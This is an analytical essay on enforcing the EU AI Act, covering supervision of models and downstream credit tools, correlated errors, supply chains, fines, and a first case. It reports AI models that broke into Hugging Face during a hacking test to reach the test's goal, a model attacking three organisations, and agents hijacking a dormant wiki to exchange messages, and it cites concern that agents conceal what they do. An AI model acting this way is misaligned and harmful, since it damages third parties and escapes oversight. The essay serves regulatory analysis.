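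A bank that uses a high-risk credit tool must assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and update the assessment when relevant facts change. D cannot carry out this duty without knowing about the switch. Its contract with C could require 30 days' notice of any new model. D could also score the same 1,000 pairs of applications every week, since a sudden shift in the results would suggest a change even if C had not announced one.

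Providers will have to register most high-risk systems in an EU database, giving the product's name, its purpose and a short description of how it works. The form has no field for the underlying model, so if the AI Office finds a serious fault in a foundation model, it can't search the database for the products that use that model. Adding the model's name and version would cost companies almost nothing and would probably help supervisors more than requiring another long document.

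### If A also sells the tool

Now suppose that A builds the credit tool itself and sells it directly to D. Before July 2026, the AI Office already had powers over systems whose provider had also developed the model, but the Act did not make those powers exclusive. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act that month, gives the Office exclusive responsibility for these systems. The same rule applies when the model and the system come from different companies in the same group, so A can't change its supervisor by moving the tool to a subsidiary.

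Article 75 leaves four categories to other authorities:

- systems related to products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices
- systems used in critical infrastructure
- systems that financial institutions provide in connection with financial services, and, according to the text, systems from law enforcement and border authorities (though the provision it refers to covers only financial institutions)
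- systems for the administration of justice

The recitals also leave the EU institutions' own systems to the European Data Protection Supervisor.

The exception depends on who provides the system, although CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) summarises the third category in a way that could suggest that the AI Office does not supervise any bank's AI tools. A is not a bank, so the AI Office supervises it as the provider of the tool, while D's financial supervisor oversees how D uses the tool. If D's own group had trained the model and built the tool, the financial supervisor would oversee the tool and the AI Office only the model.

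This arrangement makes it easier to find the cause of a fault, because the same officials can examine the scores, the tool's instructions and the model's training. The Omnibus also lets them inspect A's premises in the EU. They can recover their costs from a company that has broken the rules, which should ease the staff shortage slightly.

National authorities can act less quickly on A's tool than on C's, even though the two are identical credit tools built on the same model. If an authority suspects that A's tool breaks the law, it must send the AI Office a reasoned request through its country's contact point, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act. The authority supervises C's tool itself, so it could start an investigation the same day.

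### Supervising Grok through platform law

The AI Office is also the only AI Act supervisor for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission had already used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to open a formal investigation into X in January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the case concerned Grok, the AI tool built into X, after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform.

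At that time the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules for models, but the Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risks of its service, including those from features such as Grok. The Commission could therefore investigate X without first deciding whether xAI, Grok's developer, had met its duties as a model provider.

Platform law has a narrower reach, however. It covers Grok on X because X is a very large platform. If a small company had bought access to the same model for its own image app, the rules for very large platforms would not have applied, even if the app had produced identical images.

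Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has itself banned systems that generate such material. A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant to generate this material, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it. A future case like Grok's could therefore fall under both laws.

According to the Omnibus recitals, officials should start with the platform's own risk assessment and audits under the Digital Services Act. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards, but officials may use information from an investigation under one law to enforce the other only with the company's consent. This protects the company's right to know why it is being investigated, but it could force the Commission to ask X twice for the same test results.

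### Products that can fail together

Some evidence now supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument that a fault in one model can spread to thousands of applications. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the three wrong options. In another dataset, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

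Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. But the more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes tended to coincide, even if different companies had built them. D would therefore gain less than it might expect by checking C's tool against one that uses a rival's leading model.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used the same model and the same job description, their rankings would have been identical and 75% would have got none. Using different models therefore shuts out far fewer people than using the same one, but still far more than independent decisions would.

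Random ranking is a poor ideal, though, because someone who lacks the skills for a job should do badly at every firm. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. Two models may both fail a question simply because it is hard. Kim and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong, but some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even independent models may choose the same one.

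The same problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is automatic, because the models' errors on each question are measured against the same outcome. If two forecasters answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1 even if they shared no particular bias.

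Several agents that run on one model add strikingly little to each other. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents that used the same model. The usual formula for the number of independent opinions in such a group is:

independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For ten agents, this gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or the equivalent of about 1.4 independent agents. Ten agents trading together were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The difference is within the margin of error, so the group probably did no worse, but it did no better either. By the same formula, three credit tools with errors this closely correlated would give a bank the equivalent of about 1.3 independent opinions.

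Real hiring data suggest more modest effects. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined applications handled by pymetrics, a hiring-software company. It found 42 models in use at more than one employer and 142 pairs of employers that shared a model. Among applicants with four applications, 10% had been rejected every time. But employers' use of the same model had little effect, because very few people applied to more than one employer that used it. These were specialised hiring models, and sharing could matter more if most employers used a few foundation models.

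*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using one algorithm everywhere makes it more likely that some people will be excluded everywhere. Theoretical work that Kim and colleagues cite even suggests that applicants can benefit on average. Employers fill about the same number of jobs either way, and people with several offers can choose the one they like best. This is less reassuring for credit, because banks do not have a fixed number of loans to make. If every bank's tool undervalues parents, banks may lend less to them.

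The evidence is strong enough to affect what officials do after finding a fault. They should first run the paired applications through other tools built on A's model, which are most likely to share the fault, and then try a few tools built on rival models. A clean result from the first rival would be encouraging but only weak evidence about the others.

### Who knows where a model is in use

To test the other tools, officials must know which ones use A's model, and developers publish little about this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual assessment, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and the use and effects of the models were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The 2025 edition used new criteria and added companies, so the two averages are not directly comparable,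 but 40 is still low.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave the nine American companies a higher average score than the four others. The American companies disclosed more about how their models were used, the models' measured effects and how people could hold the company to account. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice also scored above average. The Code may have encouraged them to publish more, but companies that were already more open may also have been more willing to sign.

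Outsiders can gather some of this information from public sources. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a project by the non-profit Partnership on AI, whose researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess what 13 providers had documented publicly. A supervisor should not have to rely on public documents. The AI Office could ask each large provider for a confidential list of its main business customers and their uses, updated twice a year. The Commission already needs part of this information, because it presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

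A developer's customer list would have gaps. The developer may know its direct customers but not the companies they supply, so those customers would need to identify their own customers. Companies would also worry about competitors learning who their customers are, which is a good reason to keep the list confidential but not to withhold it from officials.

### If the model is open-weight

If a developer publishes its model's weights, others can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see their requests or switch the model off. The developer can publish a corrected version, and a regulator can order it to remove the old one, but neither step deletes copies already downloaded.

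A may also owe C less information if its model is open-source. The Act exempts open-source models without systemic risk from the documentation duty in Article 53(1)(b), if the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* warns that published weights do not guarantee openness about risks or downstream use. It describes DeepSeek and Meta as quite opaque, although open developers are more transparent than others on average. C's own duties stay the same, because a credit tool is a high-risk use whatever the model's licence.

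Open weights also have advantages for supervision. C can keep one version for years, so D's tests stay valid. An authority can run the paired test on the original model without asking A for access. B can correct the bias itself without waiting for A to agree that it exists.

However, faults can spread far through open models. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced the ancestry of 109,211 models and found that 90.1% descended from 161 base models. Most had gone through no more than two rounds of fine-tuning, but the longest chain had 40. This concentration helps officials somewhat, because they could learn something about most of the other models by testing those 161 thoroughly.

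Warnings about a model's flaws don't spread as well as the model itself. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) followed one model with a security flaw that could let an attacker run code when software loads the file. The model had spread to a software project and its published packages, 82 small web applications and 24 other models. Security warnings stayed attached to the original, so someone who used a descendant might never see them. Software can detect this kind of file flaw fairly easily. A bias against parents would be harder to trace because each round of fine-tuning could strengthen or weaken it.

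The same difficulty would weaken a ban on models from a particular country. A government that can't compel a foreign developer could bar its own contractors from using that developer's models, which would put the burden on the contractors. But the ban would work only if they knew which model lay beneath each product they bought, even when the supplier had fine-tuned and renamed it. Nationality is also a crude test of safety, because the ban would exclude a foreign model that had passed every check while admitting a domestic one that nobody had examined.

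### Who should carry the burden

One argument for putting more of the burden on the model maker is cost. Suppose 1,000 companies build on A's model and each would need to spend €20,000 to find the model's bias against parents, for a total of €20 million. A could spend €200,000 on a single test, ten times what each company would spend, and repair the model for everyone.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents an economic model of an AI supplier and a customer that would find it costly to switch. Such a customer gains little from discovering faults because it can't credibly threaten to leave. It therefore monitors less, regulators get less evidence, and the supplier has less reason to reduce harm. The supplier still produces the documents that customers require, so it looks compliant.

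In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the probability of harm is 60% if the supplier does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audit, the supplier reduces it to 37%. Lower switching costs bring it down to 27%, and adding a strong right to independent audits brings it to zero. They chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so the percentages are not forecasts. In their model, a strong enough audit right works however dependent the customer is, which favours supervising A directly over relying on C to complain.

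But application makers know things that A doesn't. A has no record of who repaid a loan, and a bias that is serious in lending may do no harm in a tool that suggests recipes. If the law made A responsible for every use, A might forbid the risky ones in its terms. The Act already gives providers of AI systems a reason to do this. If another company turns a general system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to share documentation, known failures and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may make that change.

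Heavy duties on model makers would also burden small developers most, along with those that publish their weights and can't control how others use their models. But C may also be a small company, with ten employees and a model bought from a company worth hundreds of billions. Telling C to negotiate for better information achieves little unless the law specifies what it must receive.

Each duty should probably go to the company that can carry it out most cheaply. A should test for faults likely to appear in many uses and promptly tell its customers about any it finds. C should test the complete tool on loan applications, and D should compare its decisions with what happens to its customers. The Act will come fairly close to this once the high-risk rules apply, because C and its suppliers will then have to agree in writing on the information and technical access that C needs. The Omnibus has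 added fines for suppliers that fail to do so.

B would still have no duty to document its work for anyone except a maker of high-risk systems. A rule could fix this by requiring anyone who sells or publishes a modified model to state which model they started from, what they changed and which tests they repeated. For a company like B, this would take perhaps a page, and C would know from the start that B's model was based on A's.

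## Moving from questions to orders and fines

Suppose the company whose hacking tests left out its customers' tools sends nothing by its deadline of 15 November 2027. The AI Office could propose another meeting, but the company has already ignored one written finding. The Commission can instead use powers it can enforce with fines. It may skip some of the steps below, and each step has its own conditions.

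| Step | When the Commission can take it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | It wants documents that the Act already requires, or needs other facts to judge compliance. | AI Act, Article 91 |
| Requested measures | They are "necessary and appropriate". To demand that a company reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must also have tested the model and found serious cause for concern. | AI Act, Article 93 |
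| Binding commitments | The provider of a systemic-risk model offers them during a structured dialogue. | AI Act, Article 93 |
| Interim measures | There is an urgent risk of serious damage, and the provider appears to have broken the Act. | Implementing regulation, Article 5 |
| Opening of proceedings | It is considering a fine. | Implementing regulation, Article 5 |
| Preliminary findings | It has a case against the provider and must hear the reply before any fine. | AI Act, Article 101 |
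| Fine | The provider broke a rule intentionally or negligently, and has had at least 21 days to reply to the findings. | AI Act, Article 101 |

### Requests for information

The Commission could start on 22 November by requesting the test settings and logs. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires such a request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information needed, a deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The company's lawyers may reply for it, but it remains fully responsible for what they send.

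If the company still sends nothing, Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request, and that the company risks a fine for silence only after that. The title of the first letters, "Simple request for information", fits this account. In EU competition cases, a company can leave a simple request unanswered without a fine, though it can't give a misleading answer. The Commission then adopts a formal decision that the company has to obey.

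Article 91 does not mention two kinds of request, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. The extra round therefore looks like a choice by the Commission. It is reasonable for routine questions, but it gives several more weeks to a company that wants to stall. If a danger is urgent, officials should threaten the fine in the first letter.

### Orders and a gap in them

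Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, but it can fine a company that does not carry them out, so these requests are really orders. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows three kinds:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the duty of foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU
- steps to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
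- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

This list doesn't include Article 55, which contains the main safety duties for models with systemic risk, including testing them, assessing and reducing their risks, and reporting serious incidents. The company in the example may have broken Article 55 by testing its model without the tools, but the Commission can't order it to repeat the tests until officials have tested the model themselves and found serious cause for concern.

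Lawmakers may have wanted officials to have their own evidence before interfering in a company's safety decisions. The result is still odd, because the article sets no such condition for withdrawing a model from the market. As written, the article lets the Commission remove a model more easily than order its provider to test it properly. But a court would probably demand strong evidence before upholding a withdrawal, since the Commission's actions must be proportionate.

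The threat of a fine makes up for much of this gap. The Commission does not have to test a model before fining the company for infringing Article 55, so the company has a reason to rerun the tests even if nobody can order it to.

### Binding commitments

If the company promises during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the law.

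A settlement can come much sooner than a fine and can deal with the fault directly. The company could promise to run all future hacking tests with the tools its customers get, and to let an outside evaluator check the logs.

When commitments close a case without a finding of infringement, other companies also don't learn whether the law required the change, and the next provider with the same fault can start the argument again. Enforcement is also less certain than the word "binding" suggests, because Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a requested measure but does not separately mention a broken commitment. The European Commission's implementing regulation does allow the Commission to reopen the case if a commitment is broken.

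### Interim measures

The Commission can act faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Under Article 5 of the implementing regulation, it can then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

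As written, this power applies only before the Commission opens proceedings, so officials should first decide whether they need emergency measures. Once proceedings are open, they could still try to restrict the model under Article 93.

A company might also challenge the Commission's power to impose interim measures. The AI Act's articles on requests, measures and fines for model providers do not mention interim measures, which appear only in the implementing regulation. The Act authorised that regulation to set out detailed arrangements and safeguards for proceedings. The company could argue that a power to block a product is more than a detailed arrangement. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only sets out how it does so in urgent cases. No court has ruled on this.

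### Opening a case and hearing the company

The regulation sets no standard of evidence for opening proceedings and no deadline for finishing them. Opening a case is therefore a less decisive step than it may seem. The Commission can demand documents, test models and request measures before opening one, and it may still find afterwards that the company did nothing wrong.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by a formal decision. If a downstream provider's complaint started the case, the Commission must first let that provider give its views. It can reopen the case if it relied on incomplete or misleading information, the model's developer breaks its commitments, the agreed measures don't work, or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

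If the Commission wants to impose a fine, it sends the company its preliminary findings. If it sends them on Wednesday 1 March 2028, for example, the reply period starts on the next working day and the company has until at least 22 March to reply. The company can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The reply can be up to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or roughly 40,000 words, plus annexes that contain only evidence.

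The company can see the Commission's file only after it receives the findings. It then gets every document that the findings mention, with other people's secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can usually read the rest of the file under strict terms. The company has no right to see the internal papers of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel.

Three weeks is a short minimum for a provider to dispute findings about how its model behaves, especially if it has to rerun tests. But the findings will rarely surprise the provider, since it will usually have answered several requests by then. A longer minimum would mostly help providers that had held back evidence until that stage.

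Anyone who volunteers documents for the proceedings, such as a witness, agrees that the Commission may show them to the accused company under these rules. A business that an AI agent has attacked might therefore hesitate to hand over details of its own security. The Commission can protect such details, but it should explain how before it asks for them.

### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

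| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is a fixed €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. For a company with €200 million in turnover, it is 7.5%. The actual fine can be lower, because the Commission must keep it proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the company made, including those in the Code of Practice.

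Sources disagree about the maximum fine for refusing information. Christoph puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, and applies the same limit to companies that refuse access to a model. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, sets the same 3% ceiling for breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request, giving misleading information, disobeying a requested measure and refusing access. Christoph's figures match those in Article 99 for giving misleading information to national authorities and notified bodies, so they may come from there.

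If the maximum fine for withholding documents is lower than the maximum for a serious infringement, a company with something to hide could save money by refusing to hand them over. With €20 billion in turnover, it would risk at most €200 million by refusing, but up to €600 million if the documents proved a serious infringement. A single ceiling for both removes that advantage.

A company can challenge its fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow for each day that a company fails to comply, but it sets no rate for them. The Commission may therefore find it hard to keep pressure on a company that would rather pay a single fine than comply.

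### The first case

The first test of these powers concerns last summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and a Claude model attacked three other organisations. Hugging Face reported its breach in July 2026, and on 21 July OpenAI said its models had caused it during a test of their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. DW reports that the test was meant to run in a closed environment with limited internet access, and that the models attacked Hugging Face to achieve the test's goal.

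The Commission began with informal talks, and accounts differ on when it sent formal requests. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them. But Stanciuc, drawing on Bloomberg's report, says the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

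Both dates are probably right, because there seem to have been two rounds of requests. The August letters went to much of the industry and covered general practices. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. According to Constantin, technology commissioner Virkkunen later said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The second round concerned the two companies' incidents.

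The exact date of the second round is not public, but it was no later than 14 October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the investigation. It is also unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received the August letters, since the Commission did not write to every provider and Virkkunen did not name the recipients.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January, but a spokesperson told Bloomberg the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information". The case was therefore still at the first step in the table, with no open proceedings or preliminary findings.

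OpenAI has also given the Commission an incident report about a separate case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the takeover happened in the spring and that the Commission would not say when it received the report. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". If the incident counts as serious and OpenAI waited for months, the Commission would have a simpler case than one about the quality of a risk assessment.

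### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The investigation may fail if the conduct falls outside the AI Act's scope. Under Article 2(8), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but this exemption is unlikely to help a company that sells its models.

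The wording of Article 2(8) supports the lawyers who doubt the Commission's case. So does the related recital, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which extends the exemption to "product-oriented" testing. The most awkward evidence against the Commission's case may be its own guidance, in which it tells the public that research, development and prototyping before a model's release "are not subject to this regulation".

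Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exemption more narrowly. In its view, Article 2(8) stops applying once a model is deployed, even if only inside the company. A model that employees already use for ordinary work would then come under the Act even if no customer could buy it, but a model that the company was only testing probably would not.

The best answer to the lawyers is that at least one of the models was already on sale, so testing it was not pre-release testing. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, identifies GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models in the Hugging Face breach and notes that it was available in Europe. OpenAI could reply that it was testing an unreleased version or setup. Whether that counts as pre-release testing would then depend on how much the version or setup differed from the product.

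Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the investigation have also suggested treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. Lawmakers would hardly have included "development" if it were always exempt. The companies could answer that the word refers to further work on models already on the market. But the Act does regulate some models before release, since a provider must notify the Commission of a large training run before it has anything to sell.

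There is also evidence that precautions were inadequate. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the immediate lesson of the Hugging Face incident is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". The panel has 40 independent experts, and its finding would help the Commission show negligence, though it would not settle whether the Act applied. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do, a problem that better-sealed test environments would contain but not fix.

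The companies could also argue that the Commission can't punish conduct from before 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to impose fines. Both breaches took place before that date. The Commission could avoid this argument by focusing on anything that remained inadequate afterwards.

The Commission's case therefore looks strong for a released model whose risk assessment still had the same fault in August, and weak for an unreleased model in a single test. Virkkunen has said the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). That may be true of released models, but it is doubtful for unreleased ones. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a broad reading of the exemption would put that in doubt too.

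Commitments would let both sides avoid the question. The companies could promise to isolate their tests, monitor them in real time and report any escape within a day, without conceding that the Act required these steps. That would probably reduce the danger sooner than a court case would. But the exemption would remain unclear for every other developer until lawmakers or a court clarified it.

### The pace of the Digital Services Act

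The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act gives some idea of how long a case might take. That law's duties began to apply to the largest platforms in late August 2023. The Commission sent X its first formal request on 12 October and opened proceedings on 18 December, less than four months after the duties began. The early cases then moved at very different speeds:

| Case | Proceedings opened | Outcome | Time taken |
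|---|---|---|---|
| X, on transparency and deceptive design | 18 December 2023 | Fine of €120 million, 5 December 2025 | Almost 24 months |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | Binding commitments on several points, 18 June 2025 | 15 months |
| TikTok Lite, on rewards for watching videos | 22 April 2024 | Binding commitment to withdraw the rewards, 5 August 2024 | Three and a half months |
| Meta | 30 April 2024 | First preliminary findings, 24 October 2025 | Almost 18 months |

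The Commission asked its first questions faster under the AI Act than under the Digital Services Act, 22 days after its powers began compared with about seven weeks. It has been slightly slower to open a case. By early December it had held its AI Act powers for just over four months and had already spent a year talking with providers. Christoph offers one explanation, that the Digital Services Act team was larger and could draw on years of experience with competition cases.

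If proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic opened in January 2027 and took as long as the case against X, a fine would come around the end of 2028. Both companies would probably have replaced the models involved several times by then. The case could also take longer. Officials fined X over its paid checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, where they could check the service against fairly specific rules. At the time, they were still investigating how X handled illegal content, a question closer to whether an AI company assessed its risks properly.

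The TikTok case went faster largely because the Commission threatened interim measures on the day it opened proceedings. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. The case was easy in some ways, because TikTok could drop one feature and keep the rest of its business. An AI company would resist more if the Commission threatened its best model. The case still suggests that a credible threat to a product can achieve more than the prospect of a fine, and much sooner.

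Suppose a company with €20 billion in annual turnover would lose €100 million by delaying a release to fix a fault. If it expected the maximum fine of €600 million, delaying would be cheaper on average when the chance of a fine exceeded one in six. With an expected fine of €120 million, like X's, the chance would have to exceed five in six. But if the company made a fifth of its turnover in the EU, being kept off that market would cost it about €330 million in sales a month, so two months would cost more than the maximum fine.

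### When to escalate

The argument for waiting is that companies talk more freely when they don't expect punishment. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents and volunteered documents. If the first fines under the Act are for what they disclosed, other developers may disclose less. Officials depend on such disclosures because they have too few people to find most faults themselves. Lawyers would also start to control every answer, and the engineers who understand the model might stop attending the talks.

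This argument has some force but is easily overstated. Hugging Face had already reported the breach when OpenAI took responsibility, so silence would have been risky anyway. The AI Office also judged the volunteered documents insufficient. A company that shares just enough to avoid a formal request is not being candid, and officials who accept this show other companies that they can do the same.

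Waiting also carries a risk, because companies notice when nothing happens. Christoph argues that platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once they saw the Commission send requests and publish preliminary findings. Virkkunen seems to understand this. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes her written statement that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies meet their obligations, but a statement like that loses its effect if months pass without a decision.

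It seems best for regulators to ask formal questions early and delay penalties unless a company conceals something or leaves people in danger. A request for information is not an accusation and places little burden on an honest company. Regulators should open proceedings when the answers are evasive or the fault remains. A company that promptly reports and repairs its own fault should normally pay a much smaller fine than one that hid the same fault, and perhaps no fine at all.

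EU competition law already works this way. The first member of a cartel to report it can escape a fine entirely, so each member has a reason to report before the others. Article 101 of the AI Act does not list cooperation among the factors that affect a fine, but the proportionality requirement allows the Commission to consider it. The Commission could publish a policy on this before it decides its first case. Companies would then know that it will help them to report an incident within days rather than wait for the victim to report it.

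For OpenAI and Anthropic, this approach favours opening proceedings soon if their replies leave important questions unanswered, and accepting any commitments they offer that officials can check. A large fine for the breaches alone would be hard to defend while the exemption remains in dispute. If either company has given misleading answers, the Commission should fine it for that. The company would find it harder to use the exemption as a defence against that fine, because it would have given the answers to a regulator rather than produced them in a test.
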